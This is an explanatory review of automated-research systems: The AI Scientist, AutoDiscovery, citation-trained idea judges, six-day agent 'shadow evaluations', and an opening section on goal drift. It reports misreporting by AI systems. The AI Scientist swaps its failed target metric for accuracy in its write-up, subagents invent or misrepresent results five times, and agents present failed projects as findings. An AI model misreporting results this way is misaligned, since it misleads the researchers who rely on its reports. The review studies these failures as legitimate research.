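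| | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers that it would accept | Accepted papers that it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. On the 2025 papers, which o4-mini could not have seen in training, the Automated Reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as the human committees, but it errs toward acceptance. It would accept about half the papers that ICLR had rejected, whereas the human committees rejected about half the papers that the other committee had accepted.

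When a system can produce hundreds of papers, accepting bad ones is a more serious error than rejecting good ones. Suppose 10 of 100 papers are good. With the 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the others, so only 15 per cent of the accepted papers would be good. Human reviewers, with their error rates, would accept about 5 of the good papers and 15 of the others, so about 24 per cent would be good.

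The errors also depend heavily on the choice of model and threshold. When Lu and colleagues tested reviewers in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any adjustment, accepted 95 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected. GPT-4o-mini accepted only 1 per cent of those papers, but it rejected 94 per cent of the ones the conference had accepted. The raw scores had little meaning until the team chose a threshold to fit human decisions.

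Yamada and colleagues use the Automated Reviewer to show that The AI Scientist's papers get better with newer models and more computing time. The reviewer's agreement with human decisions gives this clear trend some support. But a language model acting as a reviewer may reward the features that language models are getting better at producing. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), earlier studies found that model-written reviews put too much weight on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. A reviewer with this bias would have trouble noticing when a well-executed paper asks an uninteresting question.

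### An independent evaluation

In 2025, Joeran Beel and colleagues independently evaluated the template-based version of The AI Scientist. According to the summary by Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), five of 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and the system presented micro-batching, a standard way of splitting up training data, as a new contribution. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this mistake to the literature search, which relied on simple keywords and could miss a known method under a different name. If they are right, some ideas received high novelty ratings only because the search found no earlier work.

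Another task aimed to make neural network training more energy-efficient by reducing computation without losing accuracy. The AI Scientist wrote a new training schedule, which increased accuracy but also increased computation. The hypothesis had failed on its main prediction, yet the paper reported improved training efficiency and gave accuracy as the evidence.

The experiment was sound enough to refute the idea, but in the write-up The AI Scientist replaced the measure it had set out to improve with the one that had improved. Its reviewing step didn't catch this because, as Rasheed and colleagues explain, it checked whether the paper's methods matched its results rather than whether the results matched the original aim. Popper's advice to agree beforehand on what would refute an idea would have been enough to prevent the error. A system could follow it fairly easily by storing the prediction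 before the experiment ("computation will fall by at least 10 per cent with no loss of accuracy") and comparing it with the result in ordinary code.

### Do ratings of ideas predict results?

These ratings are useful only if someone can recognise a good idea before trying it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether human experts can do this. In an earlier study, their group collected research ideas from experts in language processing and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers who did not know the source rated the AI's ideas as more novel.

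In the new study, 43 researchers carried out the ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received an idea at random. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and could change experimental details but not the core method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

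| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects those differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI's ideas lost their initial advantage, but it is only weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

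The human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness in the second round, so harsher reviewing can't explain the result. Changes during the projects don't explain much of it either, since both groups averaged about three per project. Six AI ideas had called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced the evaluators with automatic scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues excluded those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

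The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler reason. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards, they could see whether the method beat a simple alternative, what it cost to run and which comparisons were missing. Language models are good at describing methods that would be exciting if they worked, but reviewers can't tell from a proposal how likely they are to work.

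Expert reviewers' scores for individual ideas before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated somewhat less exciting after execution. This is a problem for any system that picks ideas by their expected interestingness. The AI Scientist's own ratings could be better than the experts', but the comparison with ICLR decisions doesn't test this because it covers finished papers.

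The study was limited to ideas about new ways of prompting language models, a field in which proposals are easy to write and often fail. A newer model's ideas might also hold up better than those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Predicting how an idea will turn out is still an open problem, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

### Learning taste from citations

If a model's ratings are unreliable, training might improve them. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. In their definition, a paper's impact is the total number of citations it can expect over all future years:

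I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t. In practice they have to use the citations that papers have received so far.

Scientific Judge is a model trained to pick the more cited of two papers. It was trained on about 720,000 pairs drawn from 2.1 million papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, and one had many more citations than the other. The model was given the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose one, and was rewarded for choosing the more cited paper. In testing, it was given each pair twice with the order reversed, and an answer counted as correct only if the model was right both times.

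Tong and colleagues' largest Qwen3 model improved from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, and from 71.7 to 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, after the training period. It also got better at predicting peer-review scores and online attention. The gains remained when papers were matched by author, institution or topic, so the model has learned more than which names and subjects are popular.

Under the two-order rule, independent guessing would score 25 per cent, and a model that always chose the first paper would score zero. The smallest model scored 5.3 per cent before training and 61.9 after, so much of its gain probably came from learning to ignore the order. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent without this training, and on 1,000 pairs its gap from the best trained model is too small to matter. The pairs leave out close calls, where taste matters most.

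A more basic problem is that Scientific Judge is trained on abstracts of completed projects, which often include the main result. It is trained to predict which project attracted more citations. Someone choosing a project doesn't have that result yet, and neither did the reviewers who rated proposals in Si and colleagues' study.

Tong and colleagues used Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-up ideas. For each starting paper, the model writes several ideas as titles and abstracts, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. When an untrained model replaced Scientific Judge, the figure was 73 per cent, so most of the gain over 50 per cent didn't depend on the citation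 data.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no one carried out any of these ideas. The training rewards a model for writing abstracts that resemble those of well-cited papers, and other models then judge the results. Si and colleagues found that ideas experts rated highly before anyone carried them out could lose their lead once they were tested. Tong and colleagues' experiment shows that the model learned to write ideas that other models rate highly, which is necessary but far from sufficient for a model to learn taste from citations.

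### What a citation measures

A researcher may cite a paper because they built on it, used its data, compared their own method with it or argued that it was wrong. A high citation count is good evidence that other researchers noticed the work, and fairly good evidence that they used it. It doesn't show that the findings are true or that they help anyone outside research. For example, a wheat trial that stops breeders from wasting ten years on grain weight might save a lot of money and get few citations.

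Tong and colleagues point out that some important papers receive few citations at first, and that matching pairs by field and date cannot remove every bias. Citations also don't measure what would have happened without the paper. If three groups are about to find the same result, the first to publish may collect hundreds of citations for bringing it forward by a few months. A person choosing a research direction should care how much their work would change, and might do better with a neglected question.

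Training a system to seek citations could make this worse. In one published example, Scientific Judge compared a paper on a training algorithm with one on generating training data. It chose the algorithm paper partly because it predicted that interest in such algorithms would last longer. The prediction was sensible and correct. But if many laboratories used the same judge to choose their projects, they would crowd into the same topics, and each additional project there would be worth less than the citation record suggests.

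A better source of training data would be the results of ideas that people had tried, including the failures that never became papers. Si and colleagues propose training models to predict such results and feeding the outcomes of experiments back into the search for ideas. These results are expensive to collect. At the rates they paid, their 43 projects cost roughly $120,000 in wages, bonuses and reviewing fees, while citation data are nearly free. AutoDiscovery instead drops ratings and looks for surprising results.

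The AI Scientist runs experiments automatically, so it could obtain outcomes much more easily. It would still need a trustworthy way to decide which outcomes were good. For some ideas, it could measure the change in accuracy or in the amount of computation used, much as EURISKO tested its weapons in simulated battles. For the rest, it would have to rely on its Automated Reviewer, and would then be learning which ideas are good from another language model's judgments.

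## AutoDiscovery: searching for surprise without a research question

AutoDiscovery is a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. It receives a dataset and a budget of experiments, but no research question. It proposes its own hypotheses, tests them by running code on the data, and favours lines of enquiry whose results change a language model's estimate of whether a hypothesis is true. Its score therefore depends on what the experiment found, unlike The AI Scientist's ratings of interestingness, which are made before any experiment.

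In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for searching for surprise. Scientists often disagree about what is interesting, so a model's imitation of their ratings is unlikely to be reliable. Searching only for variety also works poorly, because a dataset allows a vast number of hypotheses and most are unproductive. They also cite a 2023 study that linked surprise to scientific impact, though that study concerned unusual combinations of research topics, not results that overturn an expectation.

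### Measuring surprise

Suppose the dataset covers hurricanes, and the hypothesis is that storms with more feminine names kill more people. AutoDiscovery first prompts a language model several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true. The answers vary because the model generates them with some randomness, and AutoDiscovery treats the share of "true" answers as the model's belief. The system then writes and runs a statistical test, gives the model the result, and repeats the question the same number of times.

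Next, it turns the answers into two Beta distributions. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, in this case the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a and b grow. If the model answers n times in each round, and says "true" k₁ times before the test and k₂ times after it, then

prior = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

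posterior = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (n − k₁) + (n − k₂))

If 8 of 10 answers are "true" before the test and 1 of 10 is "true" after it, the prior is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The posterior is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45.

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If p is the prior density and q the posterior density, it is

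D = ∫ q(θ) ln( q(θ) / p(θ) ) dθ

This is zero if the belief has not changed. In the example it is about 2.43 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. AutoDiscovery also requires the mean to reach or cross 0.5 before it counts a result as a surprise. Here the mean fell from 0.75 to 0.45, so the result counts.

If all ten answers after the test had been "true", the posterior would have been Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 0.86. The divergence would be 0.58 nats, but the result would score zero because the model's prior already favored "true". AutoDiscovery therefore doesn't reward experiments that turn a hunch into near certainty, although a lot of good science does this.

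The rule can reward a smaller change in belief but not a larger one. Suppose 6 of the 10 answers are "true" before the test. If all 10 are "true" afterwards, the divergence is 1.14 nats, but the score is zero. If 3 are "true" afterwards, the divergence is 0.50 nats, but the surprise counts because the mean falls from 0.58 to 0.45, crossing the 0.5 threshold. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no reward with one that grows with the change in the mean, because many informative hypotheses had fallen close to the threshold.

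The posterior includes the answers from before the test because language models are poor at weighing new evidence against their prior beliefs. For the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan, GPT-4o's initial belief was 0.96. After Agarwal and colleagues showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its belief dropped to 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. Combining both rounds of answers gave 0.74.

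However, the formulas treat repeated answers from one model as independent observations. With 30 answers per round in the same proportions as the first example (24 "true" before and 3 after), the divergence would be about 7.6 nats instead of 2.43, even though the hurricane data would be the same.

### Spending the budget

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis grows out of an earlier one. To decide where to add the next, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play Go. It gives each hypothesis H a value:

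value(H) = S/N + C √(2 ln M / N)

S is the number of surprises so far in the branch that starts at H, N is the number of times the search has visited that branch, and M is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, the second favours branches that the search has rarely visited, and the constant C sets the balance between them. Suppose a parent has had 22 visits, of which 20 went to a branch with 10 surprises and 2 to a branch with none. If C is 1, the values are 1.06 and 1.76, so the search visits the second branch next.

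The original version allowed each hypothesis only a few follow-ups at first, and more as the search returned to it. This kept the system from using all its resources on one branch before exploring others.

Once the search has picked a place in the tree, a language model reads the chain of earlier experiments leading to it and plans a new one. Other agents predict the outcome (this prediction is the hypothesis), write the code, run it and check the result. The search then updates the counts for every hypothesis along the chain. Each hypothesis takes 75 seconds on average. The run ends when the budget is used up, regardless of what the system has found, and another procedure then groups duplicate hypotheses.

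Human ideas about what is worthwhile still enter through the instructions. The agent that plans experiments is told to think of something "creative and interesting", so a language model's sense of what is interesting shapes the candidates, even though it isn't used to score them.

### Do the surprises surprise people?

Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, using GPT-4o and allowing 500 hypotheses per run. They compared it with simpler strategies, such as generating every hypothesis independently or always following the branch with the best record. AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than these strategies and did best on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, AutoDiscovery lost its advantage over always following the best branch. They suspect this is because o4-mini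 proposes fewer duplicates, which leaves less for a more sophisticated search to correct.

These figures count the model's own surprises, so they show only that the search is good at finding what it is rewarded for. To test whether people would be surprised too, the team had three people with master's degrees or doctorates in technical subjects rate each of more than 500 hypotheses. The hypotheses came from runs with four different rewards.

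| Reward that guided the search | Surprising to raters | Average interest (0–1) | Average usefulness (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked if it is surprised | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked if the hypothesis is interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked if the hypothesis is useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The 67 per cent is impressive, but "experts" overstates the raters' expertise. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Many were not specialists in the dataset's field, though those who said they knew it well gave similar answers. Raters were asked how likely each hypothesis was to be true, and the published survey doesn't mention showing them the results. "Surprise" therefore seems to mean that a rater's guess disagreed with the test result. If so, the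 study shows that GPT-4o and educated people tend to make the same wrong guesses. Part of the gap between the rewards probably also results from the study's design, because only Bayesian surprise depends on the test result.

The other two columns matter more for choosing a research direction. Raters found the hypotheses about equally interesting and useful whichever reward had guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. We would also see this result if surprising hypotheses were no more interesting or useful than the rest.

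Individual users have had more encouraging results. Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* (2026) includes the case of Sanchaita Hazra, an economist at the University of Utah who was studying how academics edit abstracts written by people or by AI. AutoDiscovery suggested that authors with doctorates edited the AI's abstracts substantially more than authors with lower degrees did. Hazra hadn't been looking for this, but she confirmed it independently and published it.

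### The model's own ignorance

A result can surprise a language model because it is new to science or because the model's knowledge of the literature is incomplete. A team from Ai2 and the Providence hospital network used AutoDiscovery to search The Cancer Genome Atlas, a heavily studied public collection of tumour data (Ai2, 2026). AutoDiscovery found more immune activity than expected in invasive lobular carcinoma, a breast cancer that doctors had long thought attracted few immune cells. The team found the same pattern in a second set of patients, then examined tumour samples and saw T cells, a type of immune cell, around the tumours.

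*Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response* (2018) had already reported, from an analysis of the same atlas, that lobular tumours had higher activity of almost all types of immune cell than ductal tumours, the most common kind of breast cancer. It also validated its results in a second collection of patients. GeekWire nevertheless presented AutoDiscovery's result as a finding that researchers had missed for years. AutoDiscovery may have helped oncologists by drawing attention to a neglected result, and the tissue samples are further evidence for it. Clinical trials are needed to determine whether immunotherapy helps these patients.

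Ignorance can also look like surprise under the original scoring rule. If the model's answers split evenly, the prior mean is exactly 0.5, and any change counts as surprise. In an example from Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), the model's belief that mutations in two genes, *PIK3CA* and *TP53*, rarely occur together in breast cancer rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The initial 0.50 could reflect good evidence on both sides or a lack of relevant knowledge. The revised version addresses this by letting the model answer "cannot comment", which leaves a wider distribution.

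The original system also asked the model for its prior on each hypothesis without showing it what earlier experiments had found, so several versions of one discovery could each count as a surprise. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by showing GPT-5-mini the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its prior. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85 to 53. Human experts agreed that earlier results were informative for 30 per cent of the surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 25 per cent in social science. The original AutoDiscovery lacked the observer that the formal definition of open-endedness assumes, one who learns from the whole history.

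Rewarding only the surprises that survived this check made little difference to what the search found. The team also had to discard hypotheses whose outcomes could be guessed from earlier results, choose candidates unlike those already tested, and remove duplicates during the run. Together these changes produced about 41 more surprises per 500 hypotheses, a gain of 31 per cent, and roughly half of it came from removing duplicates. One drawback is that a search that avoids predictable results will also tend to avoid replications, so the system may not return to a claim that deserves a stronger test.

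### Chance, errors and causes

Surprising results are more likely than others to be wrong. Suppose a test detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time and reports an effect 5 per cent of the time when there is none. A positive result makes a hypothesis 94 per cent likely to be true if it had an even chance before the test, but only 46 per cent likely if it had a 5 per cent chance. Negative results can mislead too, and more of AutoDiscovery's surprises involved the model rejecting a hypothesis than accepting one. A hypothesis that was 90 per cent likely to be true is still about 65 per cent likely after the test fails to find the effect.

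A system that runs hundreds of tests and looks for unexpected results will therefore collect flukes and data errors. If someone had mislabelled a column so that a well-known relationship ran backwards, the result would count as very surprising, and the search would run more tests on that branch. Those tests would use the same faulty column and could easily support the false result. Two annotators checked 175 experiments from one dataset and judged about 98 per cent to be valid and correctly coded, but correct code can still produce false results from faulty data. Users can guard against flukes by searching one part of a dataset and testing the surprising results on another. They need new data, as the Providence team had, to catch an error that runs through the whole dataset.

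A real, repeatable pattern may not have the cause it seems to have. Ai2 writes that the *PIK3CA* and *TP53* result could mean that cells carrying both mutations cannot survive. A simpler possibility is that the two mutations are common in different kinds of breast cancer. *PIK3CA* mutations are typical of hormone-sensitive tumours and *TP53* mutations of the aggressive basal-like type, so they would rarely occur together in a mixed group of patients even if a cell could survive with both.

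The hurricane data illustrate the same problem. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) compared AutoDiscovery on this dataset with their own system, which records rival explanations. In AutoDiscovery's most surprising result, the model's belief in a U-shaped relationship between the femininity of a storm's name and property damage fell from 0.73 to 0.26. Chen and colleagues' system proposed that names and deaths appear linked because all hurricanes in the 1960s had female names and several happened to be catastrophic. A researcher could check this explanation by comparing storms within the same period, whereas AutoDiscovery's result shows that one relationship is weaker than the model expected.

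### Surprise without importance

AutoDiscovery's score doesn't take into account whether a result matters. Chen and colleagues indirectly tested whether its claims were valuable on 40 datasets, using another language model to rate each claim for how well the evidence supported it and how much it added to understanding. Of AutoDiscovery's 387 claims, 36 (9.3 per cent) rated highly on both, compared with 47 of 381 (12.3 per cent) from a plain agent with no special search strategy and 64 of 261 (24.5 per cent) from Chen and colleagues' own system. The difference between AutoDiscovery and the plain agent could easily be chance, and 40 code runs per dataset give a tree search little time to learn where the surprises are. Still, the test gives no evidence that searching for surprise leads to more valuable claims.

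Krenn and Champion want computable definitions of surprise, curiosity and interest that apply to both people and machines, and they treat existing measures as rough approximations. Shannon surprisal measures how improbable an observation was, while Bayesian surprise measures how much it changes the observer's beliefs. Each frame of television static has a high Shannon surprisal, but its Bayesian surprise is close to zero for a viewer who already knows that the screen shows noise. Neither measure includes the sense of beauty that, according to a study of more than two hundred scientists, often comes with surprise in research.

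Krenn and Champion's approach to curiosity starts from programs that learn to play video games. Researchers reward these programs for taking actions whose consequences the programs cannot yet predict, and some learn to play many games without using the game's own score. Krenn and Champion also adopt a psychological account of interest, in which something is interesting if it is new and complex but seems understandable. They leave open both how to compute whether something seems understandable and whether interest would emerge by itself in a system built to be curious or surprised.

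One of their examples is IBM's 2013 Chef Watson project, which aimed to invent recipes that were both novel and good to eat. It used Bayesian surprise to measure how much a new dish would change the overall distribution of known recipes, and a second score to predict how pleasant the dish would be, based on data about flavours and what people enjoy. Professional chefs confirmed that many of the recipes were new and pleasant. With surprise alone, the program could have given high scores to combinations of ingredients that nobody would want to eat. AutoDiscovery has only the surprise score, and science has no equivalent of a database of pleasant flavours. A usable second score would have to estimate what someone could do with a finding, which depends on the person and the problem and is rarely in the dataset.

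### Is it curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that most agents built on language models should not be called curious, because the model's parameters are fixed after training. Generating more varied answers, searching a tree of ideas or looking up documents changes the model's inputs or outputs, but the model learns nothing about the world it is exploring.

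They set out five conditions for curiosity. An agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and retain what it learns after the original observations have left its working text. Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to decide for itself what to investigate.

The third condition matters most. An agent studying a new material might generate many hypotheses, test them in any order and keep notes on the failures without meeting it. A curious agent would work out what each rival hypothesis predicts and run the experiment that best separates them. The program that King's team used to choose yeast experiments in 2004 did almost exactly this, so by this standard it came closer to curiosity than many current agents, even though it had no language model.

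The argument about fixed models is weaker than the five conditions. WorldLLM, one of the systems Amayuelas and colleagues praise, meets the first four conditions by revising a written list of hypotheses, without changing the language model. They accept that learning can be stored outside the model if it shapes what the agent does next. To test this, they suggest erasing an agent's working text but keeping its stored records, then checking whether its predictions are still as accurate. Erasing the records too should remove the improvement in accuracy.

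They say AutoDiscovery "comes closest" to the fifth condition because it picks its own questions, although only within datasets that people supply. It fits the other four less well. Its tree stores results, but the original version didn't use them to update its beliefs about later hypotheses, a fault that the 2026 follow-up was meant to correct. It also chooses branches by how often they have produced surprises, a much cruder forecast than predicting what a particular experiment would reveal.

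Older research on curiosity suggests a different reward. Early curiosity-driven programs sought out whatever they predicted badly, and could get stuck on random noise because it never became predictable. Later researchers rewarded the rate at which predictions improved, so that programs would move on from both noise and things they already predicted well. A version of AutoDiscovery could do the same by measuring whether results in one branch help the model predict the next ones. It would then favour subjects where its predictions were improving over those where they kept failing, though the findings might still be of no use to anyone.

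### Steering a long investigation

By the end of May 2026, users of Ai2's hosted version had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses. Someone still has to decide which are worth following up, which is difficult. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), an account of a meeting with its Providence partners and other scientists, reports that some of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. The system became much more useful once the researchers brought in their own knowledge.

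Bodhisattwa Majumder, who helped to create AutoDiscovery, said at the meeting that current agents are hard to steer over long investigations. Scientists change their plans when an experiment fails, a new paper appears or another dataset becomes available. They need to be able to change an agent's instructions, background knowledge and tools without starting again. Ai2 says it aims to give researchers better ways to bring their judgment into the system, not necessarily to hand that judgment over to it.

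Users of the hosted version can steer a new run by describing the context of their data at the start and pasting lessons from earlier runs into an optional box called "Intent". A biologist could use the box to rule out a faulty column or an effect already well known in the field. This would probably improve the results, but it also brings back part of the research question that AutoDiscovery was designed to do without.

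## Shadow evaluations: can agents hold a research direction for six days?

The scientists at Ai2's meeting wanted agents that people could redirect during a long investigation. An agent working alone must decide for itself when to stay with a promising idea through early setbacks, when to drop a bad one, and when the work is good enough to stop. In August 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a test of these abilities in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, let it work for six days, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows the original study without seeing it.

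### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Most tests of AI research use tasks with a fixed metric, such as how fast a model trains, so a program can check whether the agent has improved it. Agents have become very good at these tasks, in loops like Karpathy's autoresearch and in more ambitious projects. In an open-ended task, the agent must also choose which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle them and when to start over, and no program can check those choices.

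Developers usually test open-ended work through blind peer review, as Sakana did with its workshop papers. Kirgis and colleagues consider this a weak measure because a reviewer may have only a few hours and know little about the exact question, and a developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted. Someone who has spent months on the same question is a better judge, and if their paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer or recall it from training.

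### Two questions and a budget

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, which Kirgis and colleagues call Personas, examines whether a language model's stable patterns of behaviour break down into separate traits that researchers can control by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The brief called for a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent or could be combined, and at least one test on a behaviour that the agent had not trained for.

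The other, TabPFN, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they started with, and many existing detectors also flag harmless differences. The brief was for a detector that would respond only when accuracy had fallen. It also had to exploit something special about these models, so that the same idea would be impossible or less effective with an ordinary model.

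The briefs contained no hints about promising approaches. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in a scaffold called OpenClaw, had $3,000 in credits for model calls, separate compute credits, a virtual machine and access to the open web. It could delegate work to subagents, one of which acted as a referee that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

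People intervened three times. They patched a bug in OpenClaw, asked for a more readable final draft, and extended the five-day deadline by a day after both agents submitted papers that their own referees would have rejected.

### How the two runs went

In trial runs, agents had committed to an approach too quickly, so the team barred them from starting to write during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The Personas agent planned to try three methods during 42 hours of exploration. It tried one, saw some basic positive results, ignored the other two and finished exploring after about five hours.

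The agent set out to show that the traits would carry over to behaviours it had not trained. An early test found no such effect, so it dropped the claim and used its computing budget to confirm the negative result on larger models. The referee gave the first draft 3 out of 10 and demanded stronger experiments, which the agent ran. It then compared its method with a rival method given the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. It spent nine hours of the extra day testing a new method, which also failed.

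The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could work. As an alternative, it offered a detector that used only the model's predictions. This ignored the brief's requirement to exploit something special about these models. Each of the ten rounds of AI review and revision ended in "Weak Reject".

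The papers' authors graded the final versions on the conference's own scales.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who co-wrote Personas, called the experiments "bizarre". The agent had picked five traits by hand, including formality and cheerfulness, and measured each mainly by counting words from a list. It had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. Viet Nguyen objected that the TabPFN paper claimed something was impossible after only a few failed attempts. Its alternative detector closely resembled published methods. The detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real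 ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. Nguyen confirmed from experience that the signals the TabPFN agent had rejected don't work. The agent was therefore right to drop them, even though its tests were weak, but it wrongly concluded that nothing else would work either.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote code to reproduce every result. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve. The team read the logs and found no significant reward hacking, which here means hiding or misrepresenting results to make a paper more attractive. Subagents invented or misrepresented results in five cases,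 but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

Earlier research had shown that training a model on narrowly harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The Personas agent also found that when it trained a model only on the style of such answers, the bad behaviour did not spread, a result that interested Africa.

### Four failures

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes, some of them broad, such as poor judgment and a lack of creativity. The failures in the logs also seem to fall into four narrower types, which call for different remedies.

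The simplest failure is forgetting an instruction. Both papers ran to a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. Ordinary code could check the page count. One agent never used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool, and both agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run but later ignored them. The scaffold periodically condenses the record of a long project, which can weaken or remove instructions.

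Abandoning a hypothesis too early is a statistical mistake. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, where a real effect could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a test detects a real effect 30 per cent of the time and gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. A negative result then lowers the probability only to 42 per cent. If the test could detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time, a negative result would lower it to 17 per cent. The agents treated negative results from weak tests as if they came from strong ones. They also started with their most ambitious ideas, so each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting.

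The same agent can easily abandon hypotheses too soon and keep a dead direction too long. It gives up hypotheses within hours, then spends days defending the paper it has built on their failure. The agents' AI referees raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. One wrote that negative results from "six hand-designed statistics" did not rule out an advantage, which was essentially Nguyen's objection. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have given the question to a new subagent with no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. By Lakatos's standard the projects were degenerating, because each revision protected the paper from criticism without predicting anything new.

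The test may be partly to blame. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to present failure as a finding. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early conclusion.

Finally, the agents misjudged when their work was finished. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee rejected the paper again. Leaving money unspent is fine if the question has been answered, but these agents stopped with papers that fell short of their own standard. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how long a task should take and underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour.

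The team repeated the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, on the Ultra setting, which coordinates several agents. This time a loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent no longer stopped early, but it used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It improved on the first run's mostly artificial data by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but it again reported a negative result from experiments that were too small.

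### Experiments on goal drift

Forgetting an instruction is a form of goal drift, which researchers have studied in simpler settings. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The model's main instructions told it to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions instead. The simulation made these goals incompatible, so the stocks in the fund showed which goal the model was following:

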